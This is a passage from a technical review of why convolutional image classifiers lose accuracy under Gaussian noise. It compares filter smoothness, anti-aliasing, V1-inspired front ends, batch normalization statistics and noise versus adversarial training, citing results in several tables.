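GoogLeNet's filters became smoother by nearly the same proportion as AlexNet's, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise fell by 30 points. Although GoogLeNet's adversarial training may have gone badly, it still produced the smooth filters that are supposed to block the noise. ResNet-50's first layer also became smoother, without any gain in accuracy. A smoother first layer is therefore not enough to make a network robust to noise.

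Later layers can undo the advantage of a smooth first layer. Suppose one smooth filter adds pixels 1 and 2, and a neighboring one adds pixels 2 and 3. If the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, pixel 2 cancels and the result is pixel 1 minus pixel 3, which is a difference filter. Its output has a poor signal-to-noise ratio even though both first-layer filters have good ones. The effect of noise on the final answer depends on the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, which is determined by all the layers together.

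Averages over filters also don't show which filters the network relies on. A few rough filters with large weights in the next layer could carry most of the noise to the output. An experimenter could test this by replacing the first layer of a standard network with smoother filters, retraining the rest on clean images and measuring accuracy under noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work encourage smooth filters during training.

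### The 3 × 3 filters of 71 robust networks

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) found a different pattern in a much larger survey, *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*. They collected 71 public networks built to withstand L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They compared these networks' 3 × 3 filters, about 616 million in total, with those of standard networks of the same 13 architectures.

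They used principal component analysis, which describes each filter as a mixture of nine basic patterns, ordered by how much of the variation among filters each accounts for. The first pattern accounted for 67% of the variation in the standard networks and 39% in the robust ones. The robust filters were therefore more varied overall, although Chen and colleagues had found that the first layer of their robust AlexNet was less varied.

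The differences were greatest in the first and deepest layers. In the first layer, almost all the robust networks had many filters that computed a weighted sum of the three colors at a single pixel. Each of these filters has one large weight per color, surrounded by weights near zero, so it is not smooth and does not average neighboring pixels.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters work as thresholds. The nonlinear function after the filter sets negative sums to zero, so a small perturbation has no effect where the sum is well below zero. They plotted the activations of one robust network and saw adversarial perturbations vanish from parts of the image, such as the cat in some maps and the background in others. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues used similar thresholds, which failed when Gaussian noise pushed pixels across them. On photographs, thresholds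 should stop noise only where the sum lies several times σ‖w‖ below zero. Gavrikov and Keuper did not test the thresholds with random noise.

In the deepest layers, the standard networks' filters mostly resembled a blur, while the robust networks' filters had more structure. Adversarial training evidently doesn't make filters smoother in every layer.

The two studies may still be compatible because they covered different layers. Gavrikov and Keuper left out the first layers of the ImageNet networks, whose filters are larger than 3 × 3, and Chen and colleagues found smoothing in those layers in all three architectures. An 11 × 11 filter can average many more neighbors than a 3 × 3 filter can. The measured difference between the distributions of robust and standard filters also fell from 0.55 on CIFAR-10 to 0.16 on CIFAR-100, and nearly disappeared on ImageNet, at 0.01. Some of the difference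 on CIFAR may come from the training data, since many robust networks were trained on extra images that were not used for their standard counterparts.

### How downsampling turns fine noise into coarse noise

Smooth filters may also reduce aliasing, in which fine detail reappears as a coarse pattern that was never in the image. Aliasing can occur in layers that skip positions. AlexNet's first layer, for example, moves its filters four pixels at a time. A wave two pixels long has the same value at every fourth pixel, so it looks like a constant in the smaller map.

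Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 as an example. Max-pooling keeps the larger value of each pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang splits the pooling into two steps, first taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. A blur between these steps changes the two outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together.

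Halving the height and width of an image by discarding pixels leaves the Gaussian noise in each remaining pixel as strong as before. The smaller image cannot represent the finest waves, so all their noise energy moves into coarser ones, which the network uses to recognize the object. An ideal low-pass filter applied before the pixels are discarded would remove three quarters of the noise energy but at most about 15% of the image energy, for a photograph whose energy falls as 1/f². Zhang's blur with weights 1, 2, 1 in each direction removes 86% of the noise energy, but it also weakens some detail that the smaller image could have kept. We calculated these figures for noise in the pixels themselves. Inside a network, earlier filters have already changed the noise's spectrum.

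Adding the blur raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and Zhang also reports better robustness to noise and other corruptions. However, he left the first downsampling convolution of both AlexNet and ResNet-50 unchanged, because computing it at every position would have taken a lot of computation. Pixel noise enters the network at this layer, and the only protection against aliasing there is the shape of the learned filters, since a smooth filter also blurs its input. This might help explain why AlexNet gained most from adversarial training, because its first layer moves more pixels at a time than ResNet-50's, which moves two. Neither Zhang nor Chen and colleagues tested this idea.

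Nonlinear layers cause aliasing, as downsampling does, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) point out in *Alias-Free Convnets*. Cutting a smooth wave off at zero creates sharp corners, which contain new fine waves that the map may be too coarse to represent. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) shows how plain downsampling of an image with impulse noise distorts the noise and breaks up edges. The paper replaces the fixed blur with one that adapts to each part of the image.

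Adversarially trained networks seem to suffer less from aliasing. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites an earlier finding that robust networks alias less in their downsampling layers than non-robust ones. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) used this correlation to design a pooling layer that downsamples without aliasing. Combined with single-step adversarial training, the layer made networks substantially more robust. It also prevented catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which a network resists the single-step attack but fails against stronger ones.

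Without adversarial training, the same layer did little. *First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025) lists results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under weak L∞ attacks of 1/255. With alias-free pooling, accuracy is 30% under PGD, compared with 27% for the ordinary network. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, it is 8%, compared with 12%. Reducing aliasing therefore seems to support adversarial training rather than explain its effect. These comparisons cover only attacks, so alias-free pooling could still help more against Gaussian noise.

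### A larger first layer

If the first layer matters as much as Chen and colleagues think, redesigning it should improve robustness without adversarial training. Suresh and colleagues tried this by giving several architectures the same new first layer, which has 256 filters of 15 × 15 pixels, followed by max-pooling over 5 × 5 squares. They trained the networks on clean images and tested them with noise of σ = 16/255, or about 0.06. Each cell below gives the original network's figure, then the modified network's.

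| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Points lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% → 83.1% | 73.3% → 78.4% | 17.9 → 4.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% → 87.1% | 44.1% → 80.2% | 48.2 → 7.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% → 80.4% | 75.1% → 67.1% | 17.4 → 13.3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.3% → 54.9% | 34.9% → 48.1% | 30.4 → 6.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% → 62.2% | 51.1% → 58.2% | 26.8 → 4.0 |

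All five modified networks lose fewer points of accuracy to noise. VGG16 still ends up less accurate than it was before the change, because its clean accuracy falls by 12 points. It is also a less clear test, because Suresh and colleagues removed its five original pooling layers when they added the new one.

Large filters might help because they can average over more pixels. By the signal-to-noise formula, equal weights on nine pixels whose pairwise correlations are all 0.9 give a ratio of about 51 at σ = 0.1, compared with 12 for the two-pixel sum. A 15 × 15 filter can average over 225 positions. Its learned weights need not be smooth, but Suresh and colleagues report that their first layer weakens high frequencies.

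They tested the three changes separately only under attack. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, accuracy under PGD was 27% for the original network, 46% with large filters alone, 45% with pooling alone, 30% with extra filters alone and 60% with all three. Pooling helped almost as much as filter size, so filter shape alone doesn't explain the overall gain. On ImageNet, the new layer made networks robust to attacks only when they also had adversarial training.

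### A first layer modeled on the visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues used fixed filters instead of learned ones. They had first compared 30 ImageNet networks with recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys. Networks that predicted the recordings better were also more accurate under weak attacks (correlation 0.85). The three adversarially trained ResNet-50s predicted the recordings better than any other network.

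They then built VOneNet, which replaces the first block of a standard network with a model of V1:

1. A bank of 512 Gabor filters, which are striped patches that fade toward the edges, scans the image. Measurements of real neurons determine the mix of stripe widths, directions and sizes. Each filter reads only one color.
2. Half of the channels set negative values to zero. The other half combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, which makes the response less dependent on the exact position of the stripes.
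3. The model adds random noise to each value, with a variance equal to the value itself, in both training and use.

The rest of the network trains on ordinary images. VOneNet versions of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a third architecture withstood attacks much better than the originals. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50 version improved moderately on noise, blur and digital corruptions.

The filters alone may not explain the robustness, because the layers after the front end train on noisy signals and could learn to tolerate noise that way. When Dapello and colleagues switched off the random noise only during attacks, much of the robustness remained, and they conclude that training with the noise had made the later layers more robust. Combining the noise with the V1 filters also improved robustness to attacks more than their separate effects would predict, so the noise alone did not account for the whole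 gain.

VOneNet is also evidence that smoother filters are not always safer. Its filters are more varied than those of standard first layers, and many are high-frequency filters with fine stripes. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, reports that removing the high-frequency filters made VOneNet more robust to blur but less robust to attacks. The mix of filters also matters. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared filters drawn from the biological measurements with filters whose properties were spread uniformly over the same kinds of patterns. With the uniform mix, robustness to corruptions on Tiny ImageNet was 8.72% lower in relative terms.

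### Smoothing the image before the network

A filter placed in front of the network gives the clearest separation between noise and attacks. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. Nearby pixels of similar color get more weight, so the filter smooths surfaces but preserves sharp edges. They trained EfficientNet-B0 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with noise of variance 0.03 (σ = 0.17), which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

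| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Gaussian noise | L∞ attack, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.5% | 31.9% | 0.2% |
| With JPEG compression | 70.0% | 46.9% | 0.6% |
| With bilateral filter | 69.0% | 60.3% | 1.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 71.0% | 57.5% | 48.1% |

The bilateral filter improves accuracy under noise as much as adversarial training does, but it gives the network almost no protection against adversarial attacks. A network can therefore be robust to strong Gaussian noise without being robust to them. The standard network's clean accuracy of 74.5% is low for CIFAR-10, so the gains might be smaller with a better baseline.

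This gain of 28 points is far larger than the 4 points that Yin and colleagues obtained with a low-pass filter on ImageNet. A low-pass filter removes both the noise and the high frequencies that make up edges, while a bilateral filter keeps much of the edges. The experiments also used different datasets, architectures and noise levels, so preserving edges may explain only part of the difference.

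The separation was less clear on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the bilateral filter raised accuracy under a weaker L∞ attack from 11% to 27%. Under an attack designed to work even when a defense hides useful gradients, the filter still raised accuracy from 16% to 31%.

Stalder and colleagues also put their full preprocessor, which adds noise and then applies bilateral filters, in front of adversarially trained networks. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 9 points for a small Wide ResNet, but by only 3 for the largest, whose comparison network had been trained on more data. They suggest that large adversarially trained networks may learn similar smoothing by themselves, or that accuracy was already approaching its ceiling. They did not examine the learned filters, which might have helped distinguish these explanations.

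## Batch normalization: when stored statistics no longer fit noisy images

Gaussian noise also changes the scale of a network's activations. ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks rescale every channel with batch normalization, using a mean and variance stored during training. Values stored from clean images no longer match the activations from noisy ones. On ImageNet, recomputing them from noisy images recovers nearly a third of the accuracy that a standard ResNet-50 loses to noise. In one study, recomputing them recovered most of the accuracy that adversarially trained networks lost.

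### How the error arises and spreads

Let z be a filter's output at one position. Batch normalization replaces it by

γ · (z − m) / s + β,

where m and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, m and s come from the current batch of images, taken over all positions. The training program also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, which the network uses at test time so that its answer for one image does not depend on the others. Noise upsets this arrangement in four steps:

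1. In a first-layer channel with filter weights w, the noise raises the variance from s² to s² + σ²‖w‖² but, apart from clipping, leaves the mean unchanged.
2. The layer still divides by the stored s, which is now too small, so the rescaled values spread too widely.
3. Next usually comes a ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. It removes the extra spread below zero but keeps the extra spread above it, so the channel's mean rises.
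4. The next layer adds up many such channels, and its own batch normalization subtracts a stored mean that no longer fits.

Suppose a channel's rescaled values on clean images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and noise adds 2 to the variance. The standard deviation becomes √3, or about 1.73. After a ReLU, the mean of a zero-mean normal distribution is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the noise raises the channel's mean output from 0.40 to 0.69.

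| One channel | Clean | Noisy, stored statistics | Noisy, recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation before the ReLU | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Part due to the image | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Part due to the noise | 0 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| Mean after the ReLU | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

If a filter in the next layer adds 16 independent channels of this kind, each with weight 1/4, its output on clean images has a mean of 1.60 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Noise raises the mean to 2.76, so normalization with the stored values centers the output on 2.0 instead of 0. A unit that was active at half of all positions is now active at about 88% of them. Weights of mixed sign would cancel part of this shift, and mostly negative weights would switch the unit off instead.

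The ReLU therefore turns random noise into a systematic shift that is about the same for every noise sample. This is one way noise can cause errors in more than half of the noisy copies of an image, which cannot happen with a single flat decision boundary.

Recomputing m and s removes the shift, but the image still accounts for only a third of the channel's variance. The accuracy regained thus indicates how much harm the wrong scale caused. The remaining loss comes from noise that later layers cannot separate from the image, or from information that the noise destroyed.

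In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) confirmed that noise changes the statistics of a ResNet-50. Two batches of different clean photographs had nearly the same means and variances, while clean and noisy versions of the same photographs differed more. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) plotted activations of a ResNet-20 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Many activations lay outside their range during training, and recomputing the statistics brought them back toward it.

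### What recomputing recovers

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) ran the most extensive test on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. For each corruption and severity, they replaced the stored means and variances of a standard ResNet-50 with those computed on the corrupted test images, without using labels or changing any weights. The last column below shows the accuracy gain as a share of the accuracy lost relative to clean images, on which the network scores 76.1%.

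| Corruption group | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics | Gain in points | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse) | 26.7% | 41.6% | 14.9 | 30% |
| Digital | 45.6% | 58.5% | 12.8 | 42% |
| Weather | 46.1% | 56.2% | 10.0 | 33% |
| Blur | 35.1% | 44.3% | 9.2 | 22% |

Correcting the statistics gains the most points on noise, but only because noise does the most damage before the correction. About 70% of the loss remains once the statistics fit the noisy images.

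Wrong statistics can cause many errors even when the images themselves have lost no information. Schneider and colleagues computed the statistics from noisy images and then tested the network on clean ones. It misclassified 93.6% of them, compared with 23.9% normally. The error was 57% with statistics from blurred images and 44% with those from the weather group, so the network's stored statistics evidently suit noisy images particularly badly. The effect may differ in size when clean statistics are applied to noisy images, however, because in this reversed test the layers divide by values that are too large and shrink the activations.

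On CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-20 at severity 3 and recomputed its batch normalization statistics from 32 corrupted images. For comparison, they also trained a separate network on each corruption to estimate the best achievable accuracy.

| Corruption | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
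| Shot noise | 46.3% | 63.7% | 88.4% |
| Impulse noise | 59.2% | 66.4% | 91.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.2% | 62.5% | 87.6% |
| Motion blur | 65.9% | 75.6% | 90.4% |
| Contrast | 80.6% | 80.6% | 91.6% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |
| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% | 86.4% |

Correcting the batch normalization statistics raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 29 points, the largest gain for any corruption listed. Training on the noise adds another 25 points. The information behind those 25 points must still be in the images, since a network with suitable weights can use it. Noise at this severity probably destroys information worth only a few points, because even networks trained on milder corruptions such as brightness reach just 92%. The standard network's errors therefore come about equally from wrong statistics and from weights that respond too strongly to noise.

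The share due to wrong statistics may be even larger. Recomputing them lowered accuracy on brightness by 8 points, probably because 32 images give unreliable estimates for this small network. Averaged over all corruptions, the network's accuracy was 68.2% with stored statistics, 73.0% when Benz and colleagues replaced both means and variances, and 79.3% when they replaced only the variances. But on ImageNet-C, replacing only the means or only the variances made ResNet-50 perform worse than leaving both as they were. This fits the calculation above, in which changing the variance in one layer alters both the mean and the variance in the next.

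Correcting the statistics in early layers helps most because the mismatch spreads from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10-C, correcting only the first third of a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7%, while correcting only the last third raised it to 74.5%. When Nado and colleagues corrected only the final normalization layer of a ResNet-20, the network did worse than with no correction.

### How many images it takes

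A single image gives poor estimates, so Schneider and colleagues mixed the new statistics with the stored ones. With n test images, the mean they used was

N/(N + n) · stored mean + n/(N + n) · new mean,

and they mixed the variances in the same way. The number N sets how many images the stored values count for. With N = 16 and one test image, the new statistics have a weight of only 1/17, yet ResNet-50's average corruption error fell from 76.7 to 71.4. Eight images brought it to 65.0 and the full test set to 62.2. Without any mixing, it took about eight images to do better than the stored statistics, and the gains leveled off after 16 to 32.

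Nado and colleagues found little further improvement beyond 100 images. Computing the statistics once, from the first batch of each corruption, and reusing them for all later batches worked almost as well as recomputing them every time. The statistics therefore help by capturing the general effect of the corruption rather than by comparing the particular images in a batch.

The method needs the corruption to stay steady. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, recomputing the statistics lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A later paper, *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023), which proposes choosing statistics for each corruption, shows that recomputed statistics need many consecutive batches to adjust after the corruption changes.

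### Networks without stored statistics

In networks with batch normalization, stored statistics that do not fit noisy images add to the damage from noise. Batch normalization cannot be the general cause, though, because AlexNet does not use it and still misclassifies most noisy images.

Schneider and colleagues tested this limit on ResNet-50. They trained one version with group normalization, which computes its statistics from each image over groups of channels, and another without normalization, using a special choice of starting weights called Fixup. These versions had average corruption errors of 72.4 and 72.0, only slightly better than the 76.7 of the version with stored statistics and much worse than the 62.2 it reached after recomputing them. They suggest that noise also shifts the activations in these networks, but that no layer exposes the shift where it could easily be corrected.

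Recomputing the statistics did not help networks trained on far more data. Schneider and colleagues found no improvement in a large ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Nado and colleagues found that recomputing made a network trained with the help of 300 million extra images worse. They suspect that many of the extra images resembled the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics already covered them. The large gains may therefore be specific to networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR alone.

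### Adversarially trained networks gain the most on ImageNet

In *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier* (2021), Nandy, Saha and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to adversarial training. They added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and tested four ResNet-50s, one of them trained on noise with σ = 0.5. Each cell gives accuracy with stored statistics, then with recomputed ones.

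| ResNet-50 | Clean | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2% → 74.4% | 11.8% → 31.0% | 0.3% → 7.7% | 0.1% → 2.4% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞, ε = 4/255 | 62.8% → 60.8% | 3.9% → 53.4% | 0.4% → 44.9% | 0.2% → 33.7% |
| Adversarially trained, L2, ε = 3 | 59.8% → 58.3% | 9.8% → 53.7% | 0.9% → 47.3% | 0.3% → 39.8% |
| Trained on noise, σ = 0.5 | 22.0% → 62.7% | 32.8% → 62.3% | 60.9% → 59.5% | 0.9% → 51.4% |

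At σ = 0.25, close to severity 4 of ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained networks do worse than the standard one with stored statistics but beat it by more than 22 points with recomputed statistics. Recomputing recovers 30% of the accuracy the standard network loses at this noise level, compared with 84% for the L∞-trained network and 88% for the L2-trained one. So most of the damage to the adversarially trained networks comes from batch normalization's rescaling with stored statistics, whereas the standard network is harmed mostly by how its weights respond to noise.

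The noise-trained network also depends on its batch normalization statistics. It classifies only 22.0% of clean images correctly when the statistics don't match those images, and 62.7% when they do.

These results may also explain why the half-space picture, which predicts that accuracy in noise should be at least as high as accuracy under attack, did not hold on ImageNet. The L2-trained network of Nandy and colleagues got 35.4% right under attack but only 9.8% in noise of σ = 0.25. With recomputed statistics, it got 37.0% and 53.7%, and its accuracy in noise stayed above its accuracy under attack even at σ = 0.75. The attack figures come from a subset of 2,000 images, and attacking a network whose statistics keep changing is difficult, so the agreement with the half-space picture is only approximate. But it suggests that adversarial training did make the network less sensitive to noise,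 and that the stored statistics hid this improvement.

The same mismatch could explain why, in Chen and colleagues' tests, adversarial training helped AlexNet under noise but harmed GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. PyTorch's versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 have batch normalization, while its AlexNet does not. Testing Chen and colleagues' networks with recomputed statistics would show whether the reversal disappears. One reason to doubt this explanation is that the adversarially trained ResNet-152 that Rusak and colleagues tested matched its standard counterpart under Gaussian noise without recomputed statistics, though it also had an extra denoising layer.

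Benz and colleagues tested publicly released adversarially trained ResNet-50s on all of ImageNet-C, recomputing the statistics from 32 images per corruption. This raised the average accuracy of the network trained with an L2 radius of 3 from 31.1% to 46.9%, and that of the standard network from 39.2% to 48.7%. Nandy and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 31.3% to 50.3% for their own L2-trained network and from 39.0% to 49.0% for the standard one. The adversarially trained network began about 8 points behind in both studies. After recomputing, it was 1.8 points behind in the first and 1.3 points ahead in the second.

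On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the statistics helps a standard network more than an adversarially trained one. Benz and colleagues found that it raised accuracy across all 15 corruptions from 74.0% to 83.1% for a standard ResNet-50, but only from 79.2% to 82.3% for one adversarially trained with an L∞ radius of 8/255. This eliminated the adversarially trained network's advantage, part of which therefore seems to come from losing less accuracy when the statistics are wrong. The noise in CIFAR-10-C is much weaker than in the ImageNet tests, which may be why the mismatch does so little harm to the adversarially trained network there.

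Nobody appears to have measured directly whether noise shifts the means and variances of adversarially trained networks less than those of standard ones. The studies above report only accuracy, which depends on both the size of the shift and how well later layers tolerate it. In the first layer, smoother filters should reduce the shift. Noise raises the standard deviation of a filter's output by only 4% when its signal-to-noise ratio is 12, but roughly doubles it when the ratio is 0.3. If adversarially trained ImageNet networks have this advantage, the large gains from recomputing the statistics imply that their later layers lose it or are unusually sensitive to scale. Recording the statistics of both kinds of network, layer by layer, on the same noisy images would distinguish these possibilities.

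Nandy and colleagues also showed that the gain does not require statistics that change with every batch. They computed the statistics from noisy images with σ = 0.5, froze them, and used the network for randomized smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and can guarantee that no change below a certain L2 length will alter that answer. For guaranteed lengths above 1.0, the L2-trained network did about as well as the noise-trained one, and above 1.5 it did better.

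### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Adversarial images have somewhat different activation statistics from clean ones, and a network trained on both has to store a compromise. AdvProp, the method that Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, introduced, avoids this by giving the network two sets of batch normalization layers:

1. The attack searches for adversarial changes while the network uses the auxiliary set, as *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes.
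2. Clean images pass through the main set and adversarial images through the auxiliary set. All the filters are shared, and the training program updates them on both kinds of image.
3. At test time, the network uses only the main set. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, this lets AdvProp improve accuracy on clean images, which ordinary adversarial training usually lowers.

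For EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, Xie and colleagues report improvements of 0.7% on ImageNet and 6.5% on ImageNet-C. The shared filters therefore learn features that help with corrupted images, even when the network never uses the adversarial statistics at test time.

Networks can get that benefit without separate statistics, at least on small images. Kireev and colleagues compared AdvProp with ordinary adversarial training at carefully chosen small radii, using a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10-C, AdvProp reached 82.9% accuracy, L∞ training 82.7% and L2 training 83.4%, against 74.6% for the standard network. On clean images, AdvProp scored 94.7%, higher than L∞ training (93.3%) and L2 training (93.6%) but lower than standard training (95.1%).

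The statistics stored during adversarial training already suit clean images, so they don't explain the low clean accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet networks. When Nandy and colleagues recomputed the statistics on clean images, the accuracy of both networks fell by 2.0 and 1.5 points. The stored statistics failed only under the much larger noise.

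## Training on random noise compared with training on adversarial examples

Training on noisy images is the most direct way to prepare a network for Gaussian noise, and it protects against that noise better than adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training with tiny perturbations produces most of the same gain without any Gaussian noise in training. On ImageNet, noise training is far ahead. Noise training can give poor results if the noise level σ is badly chosen, and so can adversarial training if the perturbation radius ε is badly chosen.

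### A shell and a ball

Both methods add a change δ to each training image x and then lower the loss on x + δ. They differ in how they choose δ.

| | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training minimizes | the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) over random δ | the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε |
| Position of x + δ | on a thin shell of radius σ√n around x | anywhere in a ball of radius ε around x |
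| Best size on CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.05, a shell of radius 2.77 | ε = 0.1 |

Kireev and colleagues obtained their best average ResNet-18 accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with the sizes in the last row. At σ = 0.05, the length of the noise vector has a standard deviation of 0.035, so practically every noisy copy is at a distance of 2.6 to 2.9 from its original. The copies therefore form a thin shell around the clean image, and a network trained only on them never sees the clean image itself. Lowering the average loss on the shell does not constrain the loss inside it, where the clean image lies.

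The average loss under noise can be low even if a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.05. The half-space formula puts that network's nearest error only 0.12 from the clean image. Adversarial training penalizes any error it finds inside the ball, but not errors outside it. The maximum loss in the ball would limit the average loss under noise only if ε were at least σ√n, and here ε is 28 times smaller.

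The half-space formula also suggests how adversarial training within a ball of radius 0.1 can help against noise of length 2 to 5. Suppose that every correctly classified image is exactly 0.1 from a flat decision boundary. The five noise levels of CIFAR-10-C would then cause errors in 0.6% to 16% of cases, or 9% on average. With the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy of 93.6%, this predicts 85% accuracy under noise, and Kireev and colleagues measured 83.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the real distances vary between images.

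### What noise training achieves

Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on noisy images, drawing σ at random between 0 and 0.4 for each image. The network gained 27 points under Gaussian noise added in memory. They also trained versions with other upper limits on σ and tested each one on clean and noisy images.

| Training σ, ImageNet | None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
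| Accuracy on clean images | 75.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 74.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy on noisy images | – | 73.9% | 70.9% | 65.2% | 59.7% | 54.0% |

Training on noise with σ = 0.4 lowers accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points, but the trained networks still make many errors on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained and tested at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the test accuracy was 62.2%. An ordinary network reaches about 95% on clean test images.

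The training program drew new noise each time it used an image, so the network could not have memorized particular noise patterns. It must have learned to recognize the training photographs through the noise, but not new ones. Adding photographs might therefore help more than adding noise. Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable, since strong noise hides much of the detail in a 32 × 32 image.

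### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues measured the average loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images while raising the noise level σ from 0 to 0.1. For the network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image, the loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on both sides, including on clean images. They call this σ-overfitting, because the network has adapted to the strength of the noise as well as its type. The adversarially trained network showed no such dip in loss.

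The remedy is to add noise to only half of each batch, as Rusak and colleagues did. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C then rises from 80.5% to 85.0%, and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. The two versions also use different noise levels, because the half-noisy one worked best at σ = 0.1.

Stored batch normalization statistics probably cause part of σ-overfitting. Nandy and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 did badly on clean images until they recomputed the statistics. A network trained on half-clean batches would store statistics that reflect both clean and noisy images. Kireev and colleagues did not test their networks with recomputed statistics. Doing so would show how much of the overfitting comes from the weights.

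The problem is more severe on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Adding noise to every training image gave 46.7% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 47.5% for the standard network and 55.2% when only half the training images had noise. When every image had noise, the best σ was 0.001, the smallest value tried. This is about a quarter of a gray level, so that network was almost a standard one, and its slightly lower accuracy could be chance variation between training runs.

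Training on half-noisy batches doesn't fully solve the problem either. On ImageNet-100, the loss still peaked near σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45. The network did better on clean images and strong noise than on the noise levels in between. Ford and colleagues drew σ at random for each image, which trains the network on those intermediate levels too.

A much smaller share of noisy images may be enough if the noise level is known in advance. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, varied the share from 0 to 100% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, running each setting ten times. At σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, accuracy under noise rose sharply once 5% of the training images were noisy and leveled off at around 10%. Larger shares lowered clean accuracy when the noise was strong. But they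 tested each network only on clean images and on noise at its training σ, so their results don't show whether 10% protects against other noise levels.

### How the perturbation radius changes the result

Adversarial training is also sensitive to the size of the perturbation. Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when trained with an L∞ radius of 1/255, compared with 74.6% for standard training. With the usual radius of 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below the standard network. They attribute this to the loss of clean accuracy, which outweighs the gain in robustness as the radius grows.

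However, training at the usual radius does not always do harm. Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained about 5 points at this radius, as did the Wide ResNet that Ford and colleagues tested on a slightly different set of corruptions. Kireev and colleagues attribute their different result to the architecture and training settings.

Their L2 results separate the effect on noise from the effect on other corruptions.

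| L2 radius ε, CIFAR-10-C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
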